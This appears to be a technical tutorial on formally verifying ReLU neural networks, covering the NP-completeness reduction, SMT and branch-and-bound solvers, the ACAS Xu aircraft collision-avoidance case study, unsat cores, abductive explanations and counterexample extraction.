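A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. A good search skips nearly all of them, but Katz and colleagues argued that no method is likely to be fast on every query, because the problem is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

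Checking a proposed solution is easy because it only requires running the network on an input. The proof also needs to show that some solution is short enough to write down. Bollig shows this by translating the query into linear real arithmetic without "for all" quantifiers, where satisfiability was already known to be NP-complete.

The other half of the proof turns a problem called 3-SAT, which is also NP-complete, into a query about a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". Bollig's example is:

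*(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4)*

The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small parts of the network, called gadgets, do the logic:

- "Not x" is 1 − x.
- "p or q or r" is 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This is 0 if all three are 0, and otherwise exactly 1, however many of them are true.
- For "and", the network adds up the results of all the conditions, and the query requires the total to equal the number of conditions, which is 3 here.

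The query is satisfiable exactly when the conditions are, so a fast solver for networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

This works only if each input is 0 or 1, which lower and upper bounds on the inputs can't enforce. If every input were 0.5, every "or" gadget would output 1, and even contradictory conditions would appear satisfiable. Katz and colleagues add another gadget for each input, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number, and require its output to lie between 0 and ε. This is meant to keep x within ε of 0 or 1, but as printed it also allows x = 0.5, where both ReLUs output 0.

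Bollig's lecture notes use a gadget that does work:

*ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5 = 0*

The first two terms are the running example with its second input fixed at 0.5, so they give the distance between x and 0.5. The equation requires this distance to be 0.5, so x must be 0 or 1. The proof therefore works with this gadget.

The difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs. Bollig notes that if the network consists only of weighted sums, linear programming decides the query in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the query's size. He adds that proving a constraint means showing that no violating input exists, and that this problem is coNP-complete. A violating input is always short evidence that the constraint fails, but nobody knows whether every constraint that holds has a similarly short proof.

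Smooth activation functions raise a more basic problem, which is whether any algorithm can check every specification. Bollig considers networks that may use the ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of the ReLU, with specifications that combine "for all" and "there exists" freely. An algorithm that could decide whether any such network meets any such specification could also decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and exponentials. Whether an algorithm can decide all those statements is known as Tarski's exponential function problem, which was still open when Bollig's notes appeared in April 2026.

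### General-purpose solvers in 2017

General-purpose SMT solvers already had clause learning when Reluplex appeared, but they did badly when Katz and colleagues compared them with Reluplex on eight queries. CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Yices solved two, in 1 and 37 seconds, and MathSat solved two, in 34 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each.

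Gurobi solved three queries in about a second each. According to its logs, it finished quickly whenever it didn't need a case split and timed out whenever it did. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results partly to the lack of direct support for ReLUs. The SAT solver has to work through the combinations of cases, with no repair step that might avoid a split.

Eight satisfiable queries on two networks are a small sample, and they don't show how the solvers compare on unsatisfiable queries. However, *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports a broadly similar result from a preliminary test, in which cvc5, the successor to CVC4, solved no query about the aircraft networks within two hours.

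### Newer search methods

According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou 2.0 by default replaces Reluplex's repair procedure with a method called DeepSoI, which adds up how far each ReLU is from being correct and tries to reduce the total to zero. In the relaxed solution above, with the input (0.5, 0.5) and h1 = h2 = 0.5, each ReLU is wrong by 0.5, so the total is 1. At the input (1, 0), with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, the total is 0 and the search ends. DeepSoI makes random moves within the relaxed constraints. If they don't succeed, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest effect on the total. It also recalculates the bounds of the whole network at each new subproblem.

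NeuralSAT brought back clause learning. Duong and colleagues argue that Reluplex and another early solver, Planet, lost most of the benefit of clause learning by handling the ReLU cases inside the theory solver, where the SAT solver couldn't access them. NeuralSAT gives the SAT solver a variable for every ReLU and uses relaxations in the theory solver to detect contradictions early. If a search takes too long, NeuralSAT restarts it with a different order of splits but keeps the learned clauses. On one difficult benchmark, clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems solved by 53%.

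Short learned clauses are more useful because they exclude more combinations. PICID, the solver that Isac and colleagues built, connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL and gets short clauses from proofs. When Marabou finds a subproblem unsatisfiable, it can produce a proof that combines certain equations and bounds into a contradiction. PICID checks which of those bounds came from case splits and puts only those splits into the clause.

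In the running example, suppose the network had a third, unrelated ReLU and the solver had split on it first. The proof that y can't exceed 1.5 wouldn't use that split, so the learned clause would leave it out and apply whether the third ReLU is active or inactive. On average, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou on the unsatisfiable queries that both could solve. On satisfiable queries the results were mixed, and in the worst case PICID was slower. Learned clauses help rule out regions, but a solver doesn't need them if it finds a violating input early by chance.

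These methods learn only from contradictions they run into. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes a method that looks for useful facts before the search begins. It takes each ReLU whose state is still open, assumes that it is active, and quickly recalculates the bounds, then does the same assuming that it is inactive. If one assumption is impossible, the other state must hold. If an assumption fixes the state of a second ReLU, the method records an implication. In the running example it would record "if the first ReLU is active, the second is inactive". A SAT solver combines these facts during the search to discard subproblems and shorten learned clauses. With this method added, Marabou proved up to 34% more queries unsatisfiable, and α,β-CROWN proved 1% to 3% more.

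α,β-CROWN's mix of bounds and case splits goes by the name *branch-and-bound*. The tool gets its bounds from a relaxation that has the top line of the triangle but only one line at the bottom. With one line above and one below, it can carry bounds through the network by multiplying matrices, without running the simplex method. A graphics processor (GPU) can do this for many subproblems at once. For the running example, the top lines alone were enough to show that y is at most 1.

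Branch-and-bound can also learn from contradictions. Davis and Wu describe how α,β-CROWN turns an impossible combination of ReLU states into an inequality called a *cut*. Let r be 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. The clause "ReLU 1 is inactive or ReLU 5 is active" becomes:

*r1 − r5 ≤ 0*

This excludes only one of the four combinations, r1 = 1 and r5 = 0. Unlike a clause, it can go directly into the linear constraints and tighten the bounds before the solver has split on either ReLU.

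### Which of these are SMT solvers?

Strictly, an SMT solver pairs a SAT solver with one or more theory solvers, a design called DPLL(T). CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat work this way. NeuralSAT and PICID do too, with clause learning. Reluplex is a theory solver for real numbers and ReLUs, and its implementation included a simple component to manage the splits. Marabou 2.0 also follows DPLL(T), although in 2024 its developers were still working on full clause learning.

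Gurobi and α,β-CROWN are not SMT solvers in this sense. Isac and colleagues write that most modern network verifiers either mix the logic and the arithmetic completely or separate them so much that little information passes between them. But the boundary is becoming less clear, because Davis and Wu's version of α,β-CROWN calls a SAT solver during its search.

A solver's architecture doesn't affect what its answer means. All these tools look for an input in the region whose output breaks the constraint, and none of their shortcuts can make them miss one. The two halves of a split together contain every input. A relaxation only adds solutions, so if the relaxed query has none, neither does the original. Learned clauses and cuts follow from the query, so they exclude only combinations that no violating input could produce. Leaving aside rounding errors and bugs, two tools can't give opposite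 answers to the same query, though one may time out on a query that the other decides.

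## What did the solver find in an aircraft collision-avoidance prototype?

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They obtained proofs, counterexamples and timeouts. Newer tools have since decided the queries that timed out.

### The system

Large commercial aircraft must already carry an older collision-avoidance system, TCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS Xu as part of the next generation. It watches for another aircraft, called the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak advisory means a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong one means 3 degrees per second.

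The original design looked up each advisory in a table of more than 2 GB. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so the developers explored replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 MB.

The advisory depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. To speed up the calculation, the developers restricted the time to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. There are five possible previous advisories, so they trained 45 networks, one for each combination of time and previous advisory. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLUs, and returns a score for each advisory, where lower is better.

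Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because a network could still give a faulty advisory for inputs between those simulated.

### Ten constraints and their results

The constraints rule out unnecessary turns, inconsistent advisories within a region where they should all agree, and strong turns when the aircraft have plenty of vertical separation. Katz and colleagues checked the first four constraints on most or all of the networks and the other six on one network each.

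| | Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Holds on 41 networks, undecided on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| 2 | Same as constraint 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Holds on 1, broken on 35 | 8 minutes for the proof, 23 hours for the counterexamples |
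| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Holds on 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower | Never "clear of conflict" | Holds on 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Holds | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Holds | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Undecided | Timed out |
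| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Broken | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" | Holds | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Holds | 5.5 hours |

Each situation is a precise input region. In constraint 3, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. The two aircraft fly in almost opposite directions, each at 960 feet per second or more, so they would reach each other in less than a second. The region for constraint 7 is far larger and covers any direction, any heading, and any distance up to 60,760 feet.

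The 171 queries gave 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The 41 proofs of constraint 1 took 394,517 seconds in total, or about 2.7 hours each, and needed more than 1.5 million case splits. The 35 counterexamples to constraint 2 took about 40 minutes each. Each network has 300 ReLUs, but the deepest nesting of splits averaged 69 or less in every row of results.

### What the answers meant for the system

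The solver found 35 violations of constraint 2, in which the network rates "clear of conflict" as the worst of the five advisories even though the intruder is slow and more than 55,000 feet away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, and the counterexamples led them to doubt the constraint instead of the networks. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which was a turn in all 36 networks checked for this constraint. A network may therefore keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away.

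Constraints 1 and 2 cover the same input region, and many networks satisfy the first but violate the second. This is possible because constraint 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" without comparing it to the other scores, so that score can stay below 1,500 and still be the highest of the five. The proofs of constraint 1 therefore don't show that the networks advise "clear of conflict" for distant aircraft.

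The counterexample to constraint 8 revealed a real fault in the network. Reluplex found an input where the previous advisory was "weak left" and the aircraft were 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. The network advised neither "clear of conflict" nor "weak left", and its advisory disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining the network would address it. The lookup table made this counterexample easier to interpret because it gave the engineers an independent record of what the network should have advised.

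The solver timed out on four networks when checking constraint 1 and on the only network tested for constraint 7, so these checks did not determine whether the constraints hold. Katz and colleagues attributed the constraint 7 timeout to the large input region and the particular network.

### Robustness at five points

The researchers also tested local robustness on one of the networks. They picked five arbitrary inputs and tried five values of δ, the largest change allowed in any coordinate.

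| | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | Holds | Holds | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Point 2 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Point 3 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Point 4 | Holds | Holds | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Point 5 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Larger boxes contain the smaller ones, so a proof for one δ also holds for every smaller δ, and a counterexample for one δ is also a counterexample for every larger δ. The largest safe δ therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05 for points 1 and 4, and is at least 0.1 for the other three.

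A binary search can narrow the gap. The solver tests the midpoint, 0.0375, and the answer shows which half contains the limit. Ten such queries would shrink the gap from 0.025 to about 0.00002, if none timed out.

In the running example, the output at the input (0.9, 0.1) is 0.8, and we require it to stay at 0.6 or above. If both inputs can move by δ, the output can fall by 2δ, so the largest safe δ is 0.1. Without knowing this limit in advance, we can search for it with a solver. Suppose the solver has proved the constraint for δ = 0.05 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.2. At the midpoint, 0.125, the output can fall to 0.55, so the query is satisfiable. At the next midpoint, 0.0875, the output can't fall below 0.625, so the query is unsatisfiable. The limit now lies between 0.0875 and 0.125.

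Proofs for larger boxes took much longer. At point 5, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. At point 1, the solver found each of the three counterexamples in four minutes or less.

Deciding how large δ should be is harder. Near the boundary between two advisories, a small change in the input should change the advisory, so a small safe δ is not a fault there. A follow-up paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), proposed limiting the change in every score instead of forbidding a change of advisory. This was tested at five arbitrary points on one network, with δ fixed at 0.018. The constraint held at three points when the scores had to change by less than 0.01, at four when the limit was 0.02, and at all five when it was 0.03. The slowest of these proofs took 10.6 hours when run in sequence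 and 2.5 hours when split across five machines.

### The same networks since 2017

New tools soon decided the open queries. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, which computes bounds on the outputs and repeatedly halves the input region where the bounds are too loose. It finished checking constraint 1 on all 45 networks in about four hours and constraint 7 in about two and a half hours. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) described its successor, Neurify, which took less than eight minutes for constraint 1 and just over nine for constraint 7. Both tools ran in parallel on several processor cores, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement.

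The networks now form a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP. The benchmark checks the first four constraints on all 45 networks, including combinations that the 2017 study left out, which brings the total to 186 queries. Each tool has 116 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, decided all 186. The constraint held in 139 cases and was broken in 47. NeuralSAT, which has the SMT design described earlier, decided 183.

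A few tools also gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The competition penalised nnenum on one query, ACT on three, and Agate, an early implementation, on 46.

Ladner and colleagues number the queries without stating which constraint each belongs to, but the numbers appear to follow the order of the constraints and networks. If so, constraint 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four whose queries timed out in 2017. Constraint 7, which also timed out in 2017, would then be violated, because α,β-CROWN found an example in 0.37 seconds where the network advises a strong turn even though the aircraft have 100 seconds before they lose their vertical separation.

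The numbering also fits the networks that Katz and colleagues excluded from constraints 3 and 4. These were the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds of remaining vertical separation. In 2026 the tools found violations of both constraints on these three networks and no others. Those violations are probably harmless, because the aircraft would pass above or below each other long before they reached the same height.

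The published results for constraint 2 conflict. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* reports that rounding errors in Reluplex produced two of the 35 counterexamples, and that neither network breaks the constraint. The 2026 results agree about the network with a previous advisory of "strong left" and a remaining time of 1 second. For the other network, seven tools found a violation. This is better evidence than the 2018 correction because the competition reruns each counterexample through the network. The count for the original 36 networks would then be 34 violations and 2 proofs.

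The 2026 results also weaken the explanation for those violations. Constraint 2 fails on five of the nine networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict", which a bias towards repeating that advisory can't explain. The region may be part of the problem, because at its lowest speed, 1,145 feet per second, the aircraft covers the minimum distance to the intruder in 49 seconds, so a turn might sometimes be sensible. This would again be a reason to change the constraint, but someone who knows the system would have to examine the five cases.

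The original benchmark is now so easy that it can't separate the best tools. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition, ReluSplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more ReLUs that the bounds can't prove always active or always inactive. Some of its 120 queries come from the aircraft networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120, while PyRAT, which had a perfect score on the original aircraft queries, decided 94.

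## What does it mean when the query is unsatisfiable?

An unsatisfiable query proves that every input in the region meets the output requirement. In the running example, if the query y > 1.5 is unsatisfiable, the network with these weights outputs at most 1.5 for every pair of real numbers x1 and x2 between 0 and 1. This assumes the solver made no mistake, and it applies to exact real arithmetic, which a computer's rounded arithmetic only approximates.

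### What follows and what doesn't

As with the robustness boxes, a proof for one region also covers every region inside it, and a proof of one limit covers every looser limit. So the output stays at or below 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0.2 and 0.5, and at or below 2 on the whole square.

An unsatisfiable answer proves nothing about inputs outside the region, however close they are. In the running example, the limit of 1.5 holds until the inputs are more than 1.5 apart, but we know that from the network's formula, not from the solver's answer. This matters for robustness proofs on images. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise definition, so the most common approach is to approximate them with small regions around the training examples. Proofs for those regions don't cover images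 that fall between them.

An unsatisfiable result also doesn't prove any other constraint, unless that constraint is a looser version of the proven one. The network in the running example satisfies "y is at most 1.5" but violates "y is at most 0.6" on the same square.

The proof also covers only the weights that were checked. If retraining the running example raises the weight from h1 to y from 1 to 1.6, the output at (1, 0) becomes 1.6, which breaks the limit. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) studies networks that engineers compress to fit on small devices, for instance by rounding a weight of 1.24 to 1.2. Even a change this small produces a different function, so the old proof doesn't apply to the compressed network.

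Finally, the answer doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that properties of this kind concern a network's inputs and outputs and not how it arrives at them. Here is a second network, with three hidden neurons instead of two:

*y = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)*

At (0.9, 0.1) it gives 1.6 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.8, the same as the running example. The two networks agree everywhere on the square, so any query about their inputs and outputs there has the same answer for both, although they calculate the distance differently.

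### Vacuous answers

A query can be unsatisfiable because its input region is empty, regardless of the network. Suppose the region requires x1 to be at least 0.8 and at most 0.7. No number meets both conditions, so no input can violate any constraint. The solver will return unsat for "y is at most 0.6", for "y is more than 0.6", and for any other constraint, on any network. Logicians call such a true but useless result *vacuous*.

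Bounds like those can arise by accident. Suppose an engineer wants to cover descent rates from 2 to 3 metres per second, but the network's input is the climb rate. The correct bounds are −3 and −2. If a script changes the sign of each bound but doesn't swap them, the region requires a climb rate of at least −2 and at most −3. Constraints that look sensible individually can also contradict each other. For example, if x1 and x2 are both between 0 and 1, adding x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 makes the region empty.

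Researchers in other fields have already studied this problem. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with describing, in 2001, specifications that pass only because their "if" part is never true, and with giving an efficient way to detect them. Such vacuity checks have since become a standard step in commercial model checkers, tools that check system designs against specifications.

Two extra queries catch most such mistakes in neural network verification.

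The simplest check is to query the input region alone, without the network or the output requirement. The answer should be sat, because unsat means the region is empty. With a sat answer, the solver also returns a point in the region, and a person can check whether it looks like a plausible input. A nonempty region may still be far smaller than intended, so it helps to repeat the query with a few known inputs that should belong to it.

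The other check is to query a constraint that is known to fail, which you can find by running the network. The running example outputs 0.8 at (0.9, 0.1), so the constraint "y is at most 0.6" is false, and its query must be sat. This catches errors that a check of the region alone would miss, such as the mixed-integer encoding with M = 0.5, where the region is fine but the ReLU constraints are wrong.

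If the suspected mistake is a missing negation, a constraint that every input breaks, such as "y is at least 3", is a better test than "y is at most 0.6", because its query is satisfiable only if the negation is there. The query for "y is at most 0.6" returns sat even without the negation, because many inputs satisfy that constraint.

### Unsat cores

A solver can also report which parts of the query it needed for its answer. Li and Li define an *unsat core* as a subset of the query's constraints that is unsatisfiable by itself. The core is *minimal* if removing any one constraint makes the rest satisfiable.

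To see how this works, add the input constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1.2 to the running example and keep the query y > 1.5. The region now has five constraints: a lower and an upper bound for each input, and the limit on their sum. We treat the network and y > 1.5 as given and ask which of the five the answer needs. There are two minimal cores:

- The four bounds. Two numbers between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart, so y is at most 1.
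- The two lower bounds and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.2. If neither number is negative, the distance between them is at most their sum, so y is at most 1.2.

Removing any one constraint from either core makes the rest satisfiable. For instance, without the lower bound on x1, the input (−1, 1) gives y = 2 and satisfies the other four constraints.

The assumptions in each core are enough to make the query unsatisfiable, but they may not all be necessary. The four bounds are enough, for example, but the query remains unsatisfiable without the two upper bounds if the limit on the sum is kept. Only the two lower bounds appear in both cores, so only they are necessary.

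A core also proves more than the original query did. The original query covers only the part of the square where the inputs add up to at most 1.2, but the four bounds alone give a proof for the whole square. The other core gives a proof for the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.2), which extends beyond the square. In the three-ReLU network from Isac and colleagues, the output can never be negative, so a minimal core leaves out the input bounds, and the result holds for every input.

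In SMT-LIB, the user turns the feature on, names the assertions of interest and asks for the core after the answer:

```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
...
(assert (! (<= 0.0 x1) :named x1-low))
(assert (! (<= x1 1.0) :named x1-high))
...
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

Each bound needs its own assertion. If one assertion joins the two bounds on x1 with "and", the unsat core can only include both or neither.

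Cores also help detect vacuous answers. If all the assertions have names and the core contains only input constraints, the input region is empty. An empty region doesn't guarantee such a core, though, because the query may have other cores and the solver may return one of those.

The core that a solver returns is often not minimal. The user can shrink it by removing one constraint at a time and rerunning the query after each removal. If the answer is still unsat, the constraint stays out, and if it is sat, the constraint goes back in. The result depends on the order in which the constraints are tested. In the example, testing the bounds on x1 and x2 first and the sum last removes both upper bounds and leaves the second core. Testing the sum first removes only the sum and leaves the four bounds.

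### Which inputs fix a decision?

The same procedure can show which features of an input are enough to fix the network's decision. Suppose the network in the running example reports "far apart" when y is more than 0.5, as it is at (0.9, 0.1), where y = 0.8. If both inputs can move by up to 0.2, they can reach (0.7, 0.3), where y = 0.4 and the decision changes. If x1 stays at 0.9 and only x2 moves, y is at least 0.6, so the decision stays the same. The value of x1 is therefore enough to fix the decision within this region, and the same calculation shows that the value of x2 is also enough on its own.

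A set of features like this is called an *abductive explanation*. To test one, a single query fixes the chosen features at their original values, lets the others vary over the region and requires a different decision. Unsat means the chosen features are enough to guarantee the original decision in that region. An explanation is *minimal* if no feature can be left out. It is then a minimal unsat core, where the only constraints considered for removal are "x1 = 0.9" and "x2 = 0.1". An explanation is *minimum* if no other has fewer features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which features 2 and 3 form a minimal explanation, but feature 1 alone would be enough.

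The usual procedure starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. A feature stays free if the query is unsat and returns to its original value if it is sat. The tests can't simply run in parallel, because two features may each be irrelevant alone but matter together. In the running example, freeing either x1 or x2 alone doesn't change the decision, but freeing both does.

For an image with hundreds of pixels, this means hundreds of queries, each of which may be slow. VeriX+, the leading tool before FAME, reduces the number by testing groups of pixels, but it still has to choose an order for trying them. Choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

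FAME frees many pixels at once. It uses a relaxation of the network to calculate, for each rival class, an upper bound on how far that class's score can exceed the original class's score. The bound is the sum of a constant and one term for each pixel that may vary. If the bound is at most 0 for every rival, all those pixels can vary together without any rival overtaking the original class. FAME chooses pixels to free greedily, starting with those that use up the least of the remaining margin. It then recalculates the bounds assuming that only a limited number of further pixels vary, which tightens the bounds and often lets it free more pixels. An optional final run of VeriX+ frees any pixels that FAME could not free because the relaxation was too coarse.

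Boumazouza and colleagues tested this on a fully connected and a convolutional network for each of two image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They took 100 samples from each set and averaged the results over those where the network was not locally robust. The robust samples need no explanation of this kind, since no allowed change to any pixel affects the decision.

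| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME without the final run | FAME with the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

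With the final run, FAME was faster on all four networks, though only barely on the first. Its explanations were smaller on three and about 6% larger on the fully connected network for traffic signs, so the reductions in size were less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. On the convolutional network for signs, the final run removed nothing on average and took more than two minutes to confirm that the explanations were already minimal.

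These explanations are long. For the fully connected network, they include on average more than a quarter of the 784 pixels in a digit image. They also apply only within the chosen region, where each pixel could change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. And they don't show how the network combines the pixels they list.

### Explanations from the proof itself

Holding features at fixed values can't express a relation between them, such as "x1 is no more than 1.5 above x2". Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, obtain such relations from the solver's proof with a technique called *Craig interpolation*. They start from one input and a query that is unsatisfiable for it. The technique produces a formula that is true of that input, mentions only the input variables and still contradicts the rest of the query. For the input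 (0.9, 0.1) and the query y > 1.5, one such formula is:

*−1.5 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 1.5*

Every input that satisfies the formula also satisfies the constraint, so one point has grown into a whole region.

One comparison of the two kinds of explanation used a small network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical features. Freeing one feature at a time took 13 solver calls per patient and left about eight features fixed on average. Interpolation took one call, ran in 0.04 seconds instead of 0.08, and left no feature fixed at a single value. However, its formulas contained 51 inequalities on average. An ordinary unsat core cut that to about 39 and took 0.56 seconds, while a minimal core cut it to about 6 and took 8 seconds. On a network with three hidden layers and 40 hidden neurons, finding minimal cores for 50 people exceeded the two-hour limit.

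Depth was also a problem, because the solver had to consider both states of every ReLU. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) fix some or all of the ReLUs in the state they have at the given input. They add those states to the explanation as conditions, so that it remains correct for the original network. In the running example at (0.9, 0.1), this replaces the network with y = x1 − x2 and adds the condition x1 > x2. The earlier method never finished on networks with more than four layers. The new one produced explanations for deeper networks, although the formulas can take up megabytes.

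The newer paper, by Kolárik and colleagues, also requires an explanation to be satisfiable. The 2025 definition included any formula that guarantees the decision, even one like "x1 is at least 0.8 and at most 0.7", which does so vacuously because no input satisfies it.

### Reusing contradictions

Searching for an explanation or for the largest safe δ produces a series of similar queries about one network. Verifiers normally start each one from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues instead keep the *conflicts* from earlier queries, which are combinations of ReLU states that no violating input can produce (*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026).

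A conflict, which is a combination of ReLU states that the old search ruled out, remains valid if the new query concerns the same network, its input region lies inside the old one, and it counts no additional outputs as violations. Any input that solved the new query with those ReLU states would also solve the old query with them, which the old search has already ruled out. The conflict remains valid even if the old query as a whole was satisfiable or timed out.

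In the running example at (0.9, 0.1), if each input can move by δ = 0.2, then x1 − x2 is at least 0.4, so the first ReLU can't be inactive. The same is true for every smaller δ. At δ = 0.5 the ReLU can be inactive, because the inputs can reach (0.4, 0.6). A binary search for the largest safe δ both raises and lowers δ, so each query can reuse conflicts only from earlier queries with a larger δ.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and measured the effect on three tasks:

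- **Largest safe δ.** For 1,000 digit images, the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The number of images finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
- **Splitting the input region.** If a query times out, the solver cuts its region in half and tries each half, which can inherit the conflicts found so far. On 491 queries from a spacecraft docking problem, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92 times.
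- **Minimal explanations.** Only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced conflicts that later queries could use. For those 70, the average explanation shrank from 849 features to 844 in the same time.

The gain on explanations is small because conflicts carry over only after some answers. After a sat answer or a timeout, the procedure puts features back, which makes the region smaller and keeps the old conflicts valid. After an unsat answer, it frees different features, so the new region no longer lies inside the old one and the conflicts from that query don't carry over. Because the procedure treats timeouts like sat answers and keeps the features in place, the explanation is still sufficient but may contain features that the procedure would have removed with a longer time limit.

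If the weights change, conflicts found on the original network can't be assumed to hold, even for an identical region. Li and Li therefore take each minimal core from the original network's proof and recheck it on the compressed network. A core that is still unsatisfiable can rule out the same combination of ReLU states in the compressed network, and the solver has to search the remaining combinations again.

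## How is a counterexample extracted, and what does it show?

A satisfiable answer comes with a value for every variable in the formula, but the counterexample consists of the input values alone.

### From the solver's values to a tested input

To check "y is at most 0.6" on the running example, we change the limit in the SMT-LIB file to 0.6, turn on an option at the top and ask for values after the answer:

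```
(set-option :produce-models true)
...
(assert (> y 0.6))
(check-sat)
(get-value (x1 x2 y))
```

A solver could print:

```
sat
((x1 (/ 7 10)) (x2 0.0) (y (/ 7 10)))
```

The value 0.7 appears as a fraction because the solver uses exact arithmetic. The command `(get-model)` would list all seven variables. It's important to read the first line before the values, because the current standard, SMT-LIB (2026), also lets a solver return values after *unknown*, and those values need not satisfy the formula.

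Some solvers simplify the query before they search, and the user or the tool then has to undo the simplification. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou numbers the variables from 0, merges variables that must be equal and removes variables that can take only one value. These steps change the numbering, so Marabou keeps a map from the old numbers to the new ones.

Suppose the input region of the running example fixes x2 at 0.1. The variables x1, x2, b1, b2, h1, h2 and y are numbered 0 to 6 in that order, so removing x2 changes b1's number from 2 to 1. If the solver finds a violation at x1 = 0.9, then b1 = 0.8. A script that ignored the map would read 0.8 as the value of x2 and run the network at (0.9, 0.8). The output there is 0.1, so there would seem to be no violation. With the map, the script recovers x2 = 0.1 and the network outputs 0.8.

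Mistakes at this stage can lose a tool many points in a competition. Agate, the early-stage tool that did badly on the aircraft queries in VNN-COMP 2026, had a last-minute bug in the code that processes its counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues count 955 Agate answers in the regular track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, each penalized 150 points. Agate's developer blames the bug for part of that result.

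We now keep only the inputs, (0.7, 0), and run the network. The first difference is 0.7 and the second is −0.7, so h1 = 0.7, h2 = 0 and y = 0.7. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and 0.7 is more than 0.6, so the counterexample is real. The comparison with 0.6 should use the user's original safety constraint, because the query may contain a ≥ where the constraint calls for a >.

The same check works on Swisa and Katz's example network, −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where an output of −0.5 or less is a violation. At (0.3, 0.7), the first ReLU gives 0.6 and the second gives 0, so the output is −0.6, which is a violation.

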